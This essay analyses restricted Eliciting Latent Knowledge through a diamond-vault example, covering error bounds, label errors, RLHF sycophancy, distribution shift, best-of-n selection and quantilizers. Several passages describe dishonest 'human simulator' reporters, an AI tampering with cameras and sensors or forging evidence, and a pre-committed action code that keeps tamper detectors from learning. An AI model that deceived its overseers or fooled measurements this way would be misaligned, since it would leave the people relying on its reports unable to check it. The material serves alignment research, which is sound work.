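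The same policies are optimal for both goals under the training distributions because the evaluator is always right there. The optimal policies differ only under a distribution where the evaluator makes mistakes.

This ambiguity is another form of the equivalence argument for restricted ELK. If the evaluator's verdict is always the honest answer in training, an agent that always matches the verdict is honest there. Either this agent or one that aims to answer honestly would therefore solve the restricted problem, though the full problem also requires honesty outside the training distribution.

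The theorem's conclusion depends on the evaluator making mistakes outside training. If $P$ is the only training distribution, the dishonest answers the proof identifies arise under some other distribution. If the evaluator made no mistakes under any distribution, the theorem would not apply. The theorem therefore shows that this kind of training cannot guarantee a solution to full ELK, but it does not rule out a solution to restricted ELK.

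Friedl and colleagues consider only agents that perform optimally under every training distribution. Real training rarely achieves this, and the first term of the inequality, the rate at which the reporter disagrees with the labels, accounts for the shortfall.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume a shared set of variables, so they don't address how to translate between a predictor's concepts and human ones. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

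Restricted ELK does not entirely avoid this difficulty. If the predictor represents nothing that corresponds to "the diamond is in the room", then $A(x,q)$ is undefined, even for an ordinary case from $P$. The owner could still test whether the reporter's answers were true, but this would only show that the reporter was accurate, not that it was honest.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, an assumption they call "overly optimistic". Their evaluator can make mistakes because of missing information, but not because of false beliefs about how the world works. Real labellers can have both problems, and label errors from either source count the same way in the inequality.

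The impossibility result also requires training to be indifferent between equally capable agents. Friedl and colleagues define this to mean that, as far as the developers can tell, the training algorithm might produce either agent. The inequality for restricted ELK requires no such assumption. The bound on dishonest answers would hold on $P$ even if training strongly favoured human simulators.

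## How good the labels must be, and what the reporter then adds

More training and testing can make the reporter's answers match the labels more closely, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. How many wrong labels the owner can accept depends on the aim. Christiano and colleagues want training to produce the direct translator, and a handful of mistakes might prevent that. Restricted ELK needs only a low rate of dishonest answers on $P$.

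### One wrong label in a billion, or one in a thousand

Only a human simulator copies people's mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues write that learning the translator requires, in some sense, labels with no systematic errors. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expected this to be a core obstacle for powerful AI because the best way to predict a label will always involve a model of the person who gives it. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful, because a method that favoured the translator when every label was right would still favour it when a small enough share was wrong. Nobody can say how small that share must be, because nobody has such a method yet.

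Christiano and colleagues imagine collecting a billion labels without a single mistake. If one label in a billion is wrong on average, the chance that all of them are correct is $(1-10^{-9})^{10^9}$, about 37 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require an error rate of about one in 20 billion. If the reporter could learn from 10,000 labels, an error rate of about one in 200,000 would give the same chance. However, they expect the hardest cases to need a lot of data, because the translator is complicated compared with the predictor. The reporter might learn faster by reusing parts of the predictor, but that could also make it easier to simulate people.

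For restricted ELK, one wrong label in a thousand adds 0.1 percentage points to the bound on dishonest answers. The owner could check a rate like this by having someone inspect the vault after each of 3,000 randomly chosen cases. If every label turns out to be true, the calculation that bounded the reporter's disagreements shows, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 0.1 percent of labels are false. Confirming a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion inspections.

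Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies that would help with either aim. Training could penalise an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative. A simulator would then gain nothing from predicting arbitrary details, such as whether a person would write "on the pedestal" or "in the room". An AI critic could also point out how a person might have misjudged a case, so that the person withholds judgment when in doubt. The remaining labels should be more reliable, but there will be fewer of them, and a sophisticated critic may be able to make people doubt anything.

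Another remedy is to look for the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers in confusing cases, then recheck or discard them. This suits isolated mistakes, but if people mislabel a whole class of cases, no single label is likely to stand out.

### Mistakes that people make predictably

A labeling mistake does the most damage when the reporter can predict it. Friedl and colleagues showed in Theorem 5.1 that training rewards copying such mistakes, and this seems to happen in language models. Developers often train chatbots on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that score well. This can make the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it agrees with users who are wrong.

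Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions with known answers and added signs that the user believed something false. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The researchers also had a chatbot write several responses and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made agreement more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and rarer on the others.

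In their theory, this bias comes from the people who compare responses. In the standard model of preferences, the strength of each preference matters as well as its direction. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer the agreeing response in nine of ten comparisons, and 99 percent prefer the correction in the tenth. In log-odds, the scale used for the reward, the preference for agreement is about +0.4 in each of the nine and −4.6 in the tenth. The total is slightly negative, so the learned reward favours correction on average, even though most people prefer agreement in nine of the ten comparisons. The experiment does not test this part of the theory directly, because it begins with finished reward models.

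An AI labeller can produce the same bias, although Shapira and colleagues take their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or AI systems, which might avoid human biases. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gemma, an open model from Google, compared responses using the constitution for Anthropic's Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still rewarded sycophancy, but a penalty added afterwards greatly reduced the effect.

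The same paper describes a second defence, keeping the information that a bias depends on out of the reward model. The vault's owner could not easily do this. If people make mistakes on foggy nights, the reporter needs information about the fog to copy those mistakes, and it can get that information from the predictor's internal state.

### Cases that nobody can judge

Suppose people can judge only 90 percent of the cases the owner cares about, and the owner leaves the rest out of the training data. $P$ then covers only the 90 percent. If the reporter departs from the honest answer in at most 0.13 percent of those, the bound for all the cases is

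$$0.9\times 0.0013+0.1\times 1\approx 0.101,$$

or about 10 percent, because the reporter could be wrong about every case that the owner left out. Keeping these cases and labelling them "can't tell" does not help. If the predictor knows what happened, "can't tell" is not the honest answer, so the label is an error.

People could guess instead, but asking a second person may not reveal that the guesses are bad. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) recruited five people for a task at which language models are far better than humans. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60 percent accurate on the test examples.

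Unsupervised elicitation tries to avoid using human labels. One method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. This can fail if nothing leads the model to use the concept the owner has in mind. In one test, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method could not discover this preference.

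Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found other weaknesses. They asked models to identify correct solutions to school maths problems, and in some prompts added that a character agreed with one of the solutions. The character's opinion was unrelated to whether the solution was correct, but adding it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points.

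Canavan and colleagues also mixed the maths solutions with political value statements, such as liberal or conservative claims about what society should do. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics. Every method they tested that used no labels for the task itself was about as confident on the political statements as on the maths. They acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic. Still, an owner who used these methods to label difficult cases could not rely on the confidence scores to show which cases have an answer. Ordinary testing would not catch the mistakes either, because nobody has the correct labels.

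### When people know something the predictor does not

A true label can differ from the honest answer. Suppose the owner swaps the diamond for a fake before the recording starts, and nothing in the video or the actions reveals the swap. The owner labels the diamond as gone, but the predictor's best guess is that it is there. The direct translator reports that guess and is penalized for it. Christiano and colleagues mention the same problem when a person's trick fools even the AI.

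If the fake has a faint flaw that the predictor ignores, the reporter might learn to spot the flaw itself. Its answers on $P$ would then be true more often than honest answers. The owner would lose nothing on $P$, but the reporter would be drawing its own conclusions instead of translating the predictor's.

If there is no such clue, training may teach the reporter to give answers that nothing supports. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites several controlled studies in which training a language model on facts it didn't already know made it state more falsehoods. According to *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), this happens because the labels force the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer.

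Grading can have a similar effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that most influential tests mark answers as either right or wrong. "I don't know" earns nothing, so a guess can only raise the score. Friedl and colleagues count a best guess as honest, but people may mistake it for knowledge.

One remedy is to train a model only on what it already knows. Developers can replace the true answers with the model's own, or remove claims the model is uncertain about. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* instead weights each example by how well the model knows the fact, and trains the model to say when it doesn't know. The resulting models were about as accurate as those with ordinary training and better at expressing uncertainty. But these methods need an estimate of what the model knows. Developers can get one from a language model by asking it test questions, but the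 vault's predictor produces only video, so the owner would need a working reporter to prepare the labels for training one.

### If $P$ covered everything the predictor learned from

The original difficulty of ELK returns if $P$ is the predictor's whole training distribution. Suppose 2 percent of the plans in it are thefts in which a screen goes up between two frames of video, and people can correctly label all the others.

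If people label only the other 98 percent, the direct translator and the human simulator both match every label. The owner therefore cannot tell from the training data which one they have, even though the translator is honest about all the plans and the simulator is wrong about 2 percent of them.

If people instead label everything by watching the video, the simulator still matches every label, but the translator now disagrees with 2 percent of them, so training favours the simulator.

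### Three ways to label harder cases

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get correct labels for cases that would fool someone watching the video. None solves the full problem, but they can still help with restricted ELK, because $P$ can include any kind of case that people can label reliably.

A trusted operator could run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that they were exploited, and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator's label is correct, so $P$ can now include tampering that one person can devise and another would miss, and a reporter that imitates the observer no longer fits the data.

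But a reporter could imitate a more thorough person, who checks for all hundred flaws. Perfect checking would take too much computation. For example, if the operator encrypted a message, an observer could take exponentially long to decrypt it. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine a reporter that checks as well as it can. They argue that if the predictor correctly forecast an innocent-looking video, it must have detected the flaw, so this reporter could detect it too. If the predictor missed the flaw, the translator would also give the wrong answer. The labels therefore give the translator no advantage over this reporter.

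The two reporters give different answers when a stronger AI corrupts the camera's memory through steps that look harmless, using a fact about transistors that no person knows. A human operator could do this only by accident, so the case almost never arises in $P$.

Operators will also give the wrong label when they wrongly believe that a trick has worked. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses, because that person may reward a misconception they share.

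AI assistants could teach people the missing science. Christiano and colleagues discuss methods such as debate and iterated amplification, which break a hard task into parts small enough for people to check. With this help, an operator might learn the fact about transistors, exploit it deliberately and label the result. $P$ could then include tampering that depends on newly learned science.

Their counterexample is about computation. They want a method that takes only slightly more of it than building the vault's AI without any protection. Training a network may take much less computation than acquiring the same knowledge through any process that people can follow. For example, a more powerful version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. With only slightly more computation,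 people might acquire only part of the predictor's knowledge. A reporter that simulated these better-informed people would still miss tampering that relied on the rest. An owner with more money could extend $P$ further, but couldn't tell from the labels how much knowledge was still missing.

The most speculative method, imitative generalisation, searches for the change to people's model of the world that would let them predict best, penalising changes they find implausible. People then adopt the resulting model and use it to run the vault and label the results. If this works, $P$ can include whatever tampering the new model lets people understand.

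However, the model that predicts best may have no nodes for "diamond" or "robber". Christiano and colleagues compare this to being given the code for a simulation of our universe. After a few years of study, people might recognise which parts of the code correspond to everyday objects, but there is no general account of how they would know they were right. Without familiar nodes, people could label only what the cameras show, and $P$ would not grow. It would be worse if the nodes kept their names but changed their meanings, because people might then confidently give wrong labels inside $P$.

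### Why have a reporter if people can already judge?

It is partly true that the reporter is useless if people can correctly label every kind of case in $P$, since they could then find out for themselves anything it reports. The vault already has a model that imitates people's judgments of videos, so a reporter trained only on labels from people watching the same videos adds little.

One reply is that people are slow. If a careful judgment takes ten minutes, one person would need about 80 years of full-time work to check a million plans. Labelling 10,000 cases to train a reporter would take about ten months, and the reporter could then check the million plans quickly. The saving is real only if those plans also come from $P$.

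The reporter can also judge a plan while the owner can still reject it. A person can open the vault the next morning and see whether the diamond is there, but by then it may be too late. The reporter can learn to judge plans from the results of these inspections.

This requires some care. In the detailed design by Christiano and colleagues, the reporter trains on internal states $z$ that the predictor infers after seeing the outcome $v$. To judge a plan in advance, it has to read states that the predictor generates from the earlier video and the actions, $x$, alone. If the predictor's probabilities are accurate, averaging over the possible outcomes gives

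$$\sum_v p(v\mid x)\,p(z\mid x,v)=p(z\mid x),$$

so the reporter sees the same mix of states in both settings. If the forecasts are inaccurate, the states may differ from those in training, and the error bound no longer strictly applies.

The best reply is that labels can come from measurements that are too slow or expensive for everyday use. The owner might pay a jeweller to examine the diamond after each of 10,000 nights, and use the results to train a reporter for all other nights. A trusted operator could also stage thefts with the fast screen, so that the video shows an undisturbed room but the inspection finds an empty pedestal. The owner could add these thefts to $P$ with correct labels, and the reporter would reveal thefts that a person watching the video could not see.

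The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains why such measurements do not solve the full problem. If the owner hides extra sensors and uses them for labelling, a reporter might learn to predict all the sensor readings and answer as a person would after seeing them. The AI may find the hidden sensors, or guess where they are from the owner's past behaviour. This reporter would be honest on $P$ if the extra readings revealed the truth there.

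Another proposal is to ask a model what a sensor *would* have shown if someone had installed it. But the model is trained only on sensors that exist. If it has evidence that the described sensor does not exist, it may predict as if something odd had happened to the data, instead of as if the sensor had been installed. Labels from this method could therefore be wrong even when the model predicts real sensors very well.

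Later inspections can fail too. The Alignment Research Center imagines an army of tiny machines that replace the objects in a room with fakes and simulate the result of almost any experiment. If someone breaks a fake egg, the machines make the sound of cracking and quickly produce a yolk. The AI might also interfere with the inspector's instruments.

An AI asked to design a revealing experiment could propose one that itself tampers with the sensors and produces false evidence of earlier tampering. Trusting only short experiments prevents this only if exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than creating new tampering, which may not be true. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, $10N+100$ steps of tampering take $N$ steps to undo. A simple attempt of 200 steps takes 10 steps to undo, but one of 3,100 steps takes 300, which is more than a simple new attempt would need. Trusting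 only short experiments could therefore make the worst tampering look the least suspicious.

### Detecting tampering with the measurements

Redwood Research proposed a way to keep using measurements as labels even when an AI may have interfered with them. In 2023 it claimed that detecting tampering would solve "average-case narrow ELK in nearly all cases", where "narrow" limits the questions rather than the inputs. The claim applies only if people can measure the outcome reliably when nobody tampers with the measurements.

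This condition removes ordinary human misjudgment from the problem. If three reliable instruments indicate that the diamond is present, either it is present or something has interfered with them. A detector that caught most of the interference would lower the rate of label errors, so the owner could include plans from a more capable AI in $P$. If $P$ contained no tampering, the measurements would already be good labels and the owner would not need a detector.

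Redwood gives two reasons why detecting measurement tampering may be easier than eliciting other kinds of knowledge. First, a failed attempt at tampering may leave evidence, as when an AI hacks only one of two cameras and they show different things. Second, successful tampering has to imitate the normal agreement between measurements, and a predictor may represent this imitation differently from real agreement. Neither idea works with a single yes-or-no measurement, although one camera recording video may be enough. Redwood's paper *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) calls the view that detection might be notably easier "quite speculative". The paper also tests several detectors.

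The Alignment Research Center had already described a case that would defeat the search for failed attempts. An AI commits in advance to a code computed from its next 50,000 actions, and installs a device that cuts power to its motors if its actions do not match the code. Any small change to the plan then stops the AI before it can tamper, so a detector would have no clumsy versions of successful tampering to learn from. This shows only that such a plan is possible, and the clumsy thefts in the vault example suggest that many real attempts would be less exact.

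Redwood's example of a suitable task is running a power plant. An AI might buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any, or hack the meters, but people can measure the output, the fuel and the money in many independent ways. Redwood concedes that other tasks do not divide into short-term results that people can measure. For example, if people can recognise good AI safety research only once it has fully solved a problem, even a perfect tampering detector would not expose an AI that avoided doing good research.

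A researcher who had used the benchmarks went further, objecting that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for *most* of the important tasks people want advanced AI to do. This objection is about how often such measurements exist, which the "nearly all cases" claim depends on, and not about whether detecting tampering would be enough when they do. Redwood's power plant example shows that some valuable tasks can be measured this way, but neither Redwood nor the critic surveys enough tasks to establish whether most can.

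## How much of the error bound survives when the inputs change

The error rate $\varepsilon$ applies to cases drawn from $P$, but different cases will soon occur at the vault. The nights may get foggier, burglars may change their methods, and a stronger AI may propose plans that the weak one never tried. Let $Q$ be the distribution of cases, each with its question, that the reporter receives in use. As long as nobody retrains the predictor, the honest answer to each case stays the same and only the frequencies of the cases change. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

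### Two simple bounds

Let $E$ be the set of cases in which the reporter departs from the honest answer, so that $P(E)\le\varepsilon$. Suppose no case is more than $W$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$. Adding up the probabilities of the cases in $E$ gives

$$Q(E)=\sum_{x\in E}Q(x)\;\le\;\sum_{x\in E}W\,P(x)\;=\;W\,P(E)\;\le\;W\varepsilon.$$

Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, prove the same inequality for continuous distributions. They use it to show that a problem that is efficiently learnable without a shift is still efficiently learnable with one, although the learner needs more examples as $W$ grows.

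The second bound uses the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of cases. Since $E$ is one such set,

$$Q(E)\le\varepsilon+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Take $\varepsilon$ to be 0.03 percent, the limit that the owner's perfect test result supported, and assume that every label was correct. Suppose 5 percent of nights are foggy under $P$ and 10 percent under $Q$, and nothing else changes. Foggy cases are twice as likely under $Q$, so $W$ is 2 and the reporter errs in at most 0.06 percent of cases. The total variation distance is 5 percentage points, so the second bound is 5.03 percent. It is much weaker because it allows for the reporter being wrong on all the extra foggy nights, even though it was rarely wrong on foggy nights before.

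The second bound does better when $Q$ adds a few new kinds of cases. Suppose one in a thousand cases from $Q$ is a kind of theft that $P$ never produces, and the rest come from $P$. No finite $W$ exists, so the first bound puts no limit on the error. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is only 0.1 percentage points, so by the second bound the reporter errs in at most 0.13 percent of cases.

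The two ideas also work together. For any $W$ the owner cares to choose,

$$Q(E)\;\le\;W\varepsilon+Q(\text{cases more than }W\text{ times as likely under }Q).$$

If the fog doubles and the new thefts appear as well, setting $W$ to 2 gives 0.06 + 0.1, or 0.16 percent.

### Cases that $P$ never produces

In that sum, the 0.1 percent is the share of new thefts, since the reporter could be wrong about all of them. If $Q$ consists entirely of new cases, the total variation distance is 1 and the second bound on the error rate is $1+\varepsilon$, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

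A better proof would not extend the error bound to changed inputs without further assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, notes that two problems can match in everything a learner observes yet differ on cases outside the training distribution. Reporting what the predictor represents and reporting what a person would conclude are two such problems.

A network may still succeed where the bound is empty. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* describes a network that learns to recognise forks with three or five tines. A four-tined fork is new, but training cases surround it, and a network that has learned what makes something a fork should recognise it. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further from anything in training. Both bounds are empty for either fork, because the training distribution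 produces neither. Expecting success on the first but worrying about the second requires a view about how the network generalises, which its training error rate does not provide.

### A bound based on disagreement

Even when $Q$ contains nothing new, the owner has to know how far $Q$ is from $P$. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010) that nobody can estimate total variation distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. This distance is also stricter than necessary, because it considers every possible set of cases, including sets on which no plausible classifier would make its mistakes.

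Their alternative looks only at sets where two classifiers disagree. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of reporters that training could produce for one yes-or-no question, and define

$$D(P,Q)=\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_P[h\neq h']-\Pr_Q[h\neq h']\Big|.$$

This is half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence. It measures how much the disagreement between two reporters can change from $P$ to $Q$. If $\mathcal H$ is not too complex, the owner can estimate $D$ from unlabelled cases. Writing $e_P(h)$ and $e_Q(h)$ for the error rates of a reporter $h$, the bound is

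$$e_Q(h)\;\le\;e_P(h)+D(P,Q)+\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $e_P(h^*)+e_Q(h^*)$ that any single reporter $h^*$ in $\mathcal H$ achieves.

The proof takes three steps. On $Q$, the reporter $h$ can be wrong only if $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most $D$ higher on $Q$ than on $P$. On $P$, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens with probability at most $e_P(h)+e_P(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

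If $\mathcal H$ contains the direct translator, $\lambda$ is zero, because the translator gives the honest answer under both distributions. But $\mathcal H$ probably contains the human simulator too. If the simulator is always right on $P$, the two reporters never disagree there. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the cases from $Q$, then $D$ and the bound are both at least $d$. For example, the bound is at least 2 percent if 2 percent of the cases from $Q$ are thefts with the fast screen, and 100 percent if all of them are.

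The bound has to be this high because it must hold for every reporter in $\mathcal H$, including the simulator, whose error rate on $Q$ is $d$. A smaller bound would require some reason to exclude the simulator from $\mathcal H$.

In the vault, removing the information that distinguishes $P$ from $Q$ would shrink $D$ but increase $\lambda$. The predictor's representation of the tampering distinguishes a theft with the fast screen from a quiet night, and without it no reporter could answer honestly about both. Domain-adversarial training tries to remove such information by teaching a network features that are useful for the task but that a second network cannot use to tell the distributions apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out more generally that making inputs look similar cannot create labels where the training data had none.

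### What an agent's behaviour leaves open

A similar limit applies to predicting what an agent will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best. In the environment where people observe it, its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct. The observers know its goal, have unlimited data on its decisions and their results, and want to rule out at least one decision in a changed environment.

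In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Among the observed patients, treatment A works for 40 percent and treatment B for 60 percent. The AI must then treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a level 40 percent of the observed patients had naturally. Two world models fit all the observations. In the first, B works for 80 percent of patients on the drug and A for 20 percent. In the second, A works for 80 percent and B for 40 percent. The observers don't know which model the AI has learned, so they can't tell which treatment it will choose.

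They could do so if the change were milder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of the observed patients already had this blood pressure, and that B worked for 90 percent of them and A for 20 percent. Even if B always fails and A always works for the other 10 percent once they are on the drug, B succeeds for 81 percent of all patients and A for 28 percent. B is therefore better under every world model that fits the data. As with total variation distance, the uncertainty comes from the 10 percent of patients whose circumstances have changed.

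Bellot and colleagues prove an exact condition for changes of this kind, where someone fixes a variable at a known value. If the AI knows only that certain variables have changed in some way, but not how, the observers can never rule out any decision. Observing the AI in more environments narrows the possibilities. Data on what the new patients are like can also narrow them, but in the paper's example of a move to older patients, such data were not enough to rule out either treatment.

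The vault's owner is worse off in one respect, because the reporter's goal is also in doubt. Bellot and colleagues allow for an agent that has learned a substitute goal, but no prediction is possible without an assumption about how closely that goal tracks the intended one. Friedl and colleagues point out that this assumption excludes goals that are uncorrelated with the intended one after a shift. Matching a person's verdict can be such a goal, since a reporter that pursues it always gives the dishonest answer on thefts that fool everyone.

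These are limits on what behaviour alone can prove. They don't show that the bad outcome is likely, and someone who could inspect the agent's world model might be able to predict much more.

### Shifts that nobody chose

Many real changes are far from the worst case. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) report that bounds based on $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence are usually too loose to be useful. They propose a bound for the one classifier the owner has. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on cases from $P$ and disagree with it on unlabelled cases from $Q$. If even the best critic they can find agrees with the classifier on most of $Q$, they conclude that the classifier's error rate on $Q$ is probably low.

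The bound was tested on 11 collections of images, including satellite and medical ones, with many kinds of shift. With critics that could use all the features inside the network, and without domain-adversarial training, the bound held for every shift but overstated the error rate by 28 percentage points on average. A tighter version, whose critics used only the network's outputs, held for 99 percent of the shifts. With domain-adversarial training, the tighter version held for only 75 percent, because this training suppresses the differences that a critic needs.

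The method assumes that the correct labels differ from the classifier's answers no more than the critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg defend this assumption by arguing that the correct labels are not chosen to defeat a particular classifier. Otherwise, they say, accuracy on new data would be exactly zero, which hardly ever happens.

That assumption is fair for satellite photographs, and perhaps for a foggier winter at the vault. It is less safe when the reporter is a human simulator. To detect one, the critic would have to learn direct translation, and if that is too complicated for it to learn, the bound will be too low. The assumption is weaker still when something chooses the cases, as the vault's planner does.

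### How a planner changes the distribution

Suppose the planner draws $n$ plans independently from $P$ and keeps the one whose predicted video scores best. The plan it keeps is not a typical draw from $P$. However, it can belong to a set $B$ only if at least one of the $n$ plans does, which has probability at most $nP(B)$. So $W$ is at most $n$.

If a plan scores higher than a fraction $u$ of the plans in $P$, and there are no ties, its probability of being the winner is $nu^{n-1}$ times its probability under $P$. This factor reaches $n$ for the very best plans and is almost zero for a plan in the middle of the ranking once $n$ is large. The planner therefore puts nearly all the weight on a small part of $P$, which may have contributed very few cases to the owner's test.

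Now suppose that in 0.03 percent of the plans the diamond is stolen and the reporter answers that it is safe. These missed thefts might also produce the best videos. A real defence may involve a scuffle or some smoke, while a forged picture can be as tidy as the planner likes. If every missed theft outscores every other plan, the planner will choose one whenever there is one among the $n$, which happens with probability

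$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The table compares this with the two bounds. The formula for the total variation distance comes from *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), which studies how far choosing the best of $n$ responses moves a model from its original distribution.

| Plans drawn | Bound from $W=n$ | Bound from total variation | Chance that the chosen plan is a missed theft |
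|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 percent | 0.03 percent | 0.03 percent |
| 10 | 0.3 percent | 70 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent | 95 percent | 3 percent |
| 1,000 | 30 percent | 99 percent | 26 percent |
| 10,000 | None | 99.9 percent | 95 percent |

The last figure is linked to the owner's test of 10,000 cases, which could not rule out any error rate that had at least a 5 percent chance of going undetected. At the highest such rate, a new sample of 10,000 plans has a 95 percent chance of containing an error. A planner that considers as many plans as the owner tested can therefore be very likely to find a mistake that the test missed.

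The owner would need an $\varepsilon$ of about one in a million to keep the risk at 1 percent while the planner compares 10,000 plans. Confirming that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about three million cases without an error.

All this assumes the worst case, in which the plans the reporter is wrong about score highest. If the score had nothing to do with whether the reporter was wrong, the chance that the chosen plan was a missed theft would be 0.03 percent for any $n$. The owner can't tell from $\varepsilon$ which situation applies.

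Researchers who study language models often measure such shifts by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the probability ratio. Mroueh proves that when the best of $n$ plans is chosen, the divergence is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 for 100 plans and 8.2 for 10,000. The KL divergence roughly doubles, while the risk in the table rises from 3 to 95 percent.

### Searching until something passes

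A planner could also skip the ranking and try plans until the reporter approves one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this for AI systems that generate answers and check them. If a share $p$ of the plans work, and the reporter approves a share $\tau$ of those that work and $f$ of those that fail, then the share of approved plans that work is

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose the reporter approves every plan that works and 1 percent of those that fail. Against a clumsy burglar, half the plans might work, in which case 99 percent of the approved plans work. Against a skilled burglar, perhaps one plan in a thousand works, in which case only 9 percent of the approved plans work. The reporter is wrong about no more than 1 percent of all plans in either case. But against the skilled burglar it approves only about 1.1 percent of plans, so choosing only from approved plans makes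 each of them about 91 times as likely to be chosen as before, and most of them fail.

Experiments with language models show the same pattern. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), models wrote programs repeatedly until one passed a set of tests. The more attempts they made, the more often the program that passed was wrong. If a wrong program does enough harm relative to the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts is small, and sometimes zero. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted, and found that false acceptances were more common on problems that had taken more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated how common these false acceptances were.

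### Limiting the search

The owner can keep $W$ small by making the planner less selective. Jessica Taylor proposed a *quantilizer*, which ranks the actions in a trusted distribution and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. This makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). With $P$ as the trusted distribution and $q$ at 10 percent, the chosen plan is a missed theft at most 0.3 percent of the time, however highly the planner ranks missed thefts.

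The drawback is that the vault often passes over the plan that looks best, which may really be the best. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed objectives. Full optimisers scored well on the flawed objective and badly on the true one, and the quantilizers beat them on all three tasks. But a quantilizer clearly beat simple imitation of the human demonstrations on only one task, a hopping robot.

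The guarantee also depends on every plan coming from the trusted distribution. Carey shows that if there is no limit on how harmful an action can be, a strategy with any chance of taking an action outside that distribution can do arbitrarily badly.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn more reward, does not sample from a fixed distribution in this way. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study systems trained to maximise a reward that another model has learned from data. They prove that a sufficiently small error in the learned reward guarantees good results, but that for any fixed error, some data distributions allow poor results. The first bound helps explain why both hold. If $P$ gives every case some probability, $W$ is finite, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes $W\varepsilon$ small. But once $\varepsilon$ is fixed,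 $P$ may give the dangerous cases so little probability that the reporter could be wrong about all of them.

The vault's search also isn't limited to plans drawn from $P$. Once a stronger AI proposes a theft that uses the fast screen, no finite $W$ covers that plan, so $\varepsilon$ doesn't limit the chance that the reporter will say the diamond is safe.

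## Recognising that a case is unlike the training cases

The owner could still use the reporter if an alarm went off whenever a plan fell outside $P$. Without one, the owner can't tell which of the reporter's answers the error bound covers.

### Detectors that use only the input

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual an input is and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Suppose the owner builds one for the vault's video. After a staff party, paper streamers hang from the ceiling. $P$ never produces streamers, so the detector flags the video, although the diamond is on its pedestal and the reporter would probably have said so. The next night, a burglar puts up the screen between two frames. The video shows an undisturbed room, so the detector doesn't flag it.

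The input also includes the plan's actions, so a detector that used them could tell the theft from a quiet night. But a stronger AI's plans contain long sequences of actions that the weak AI never produced, whether the plans guard the diamond or forge its picture. A detector sensitive enough to flag the forgeries might flag all these plans, since all of them are new. If the owner rejected every flagged plan, they would get no benefit from the stronger AI.

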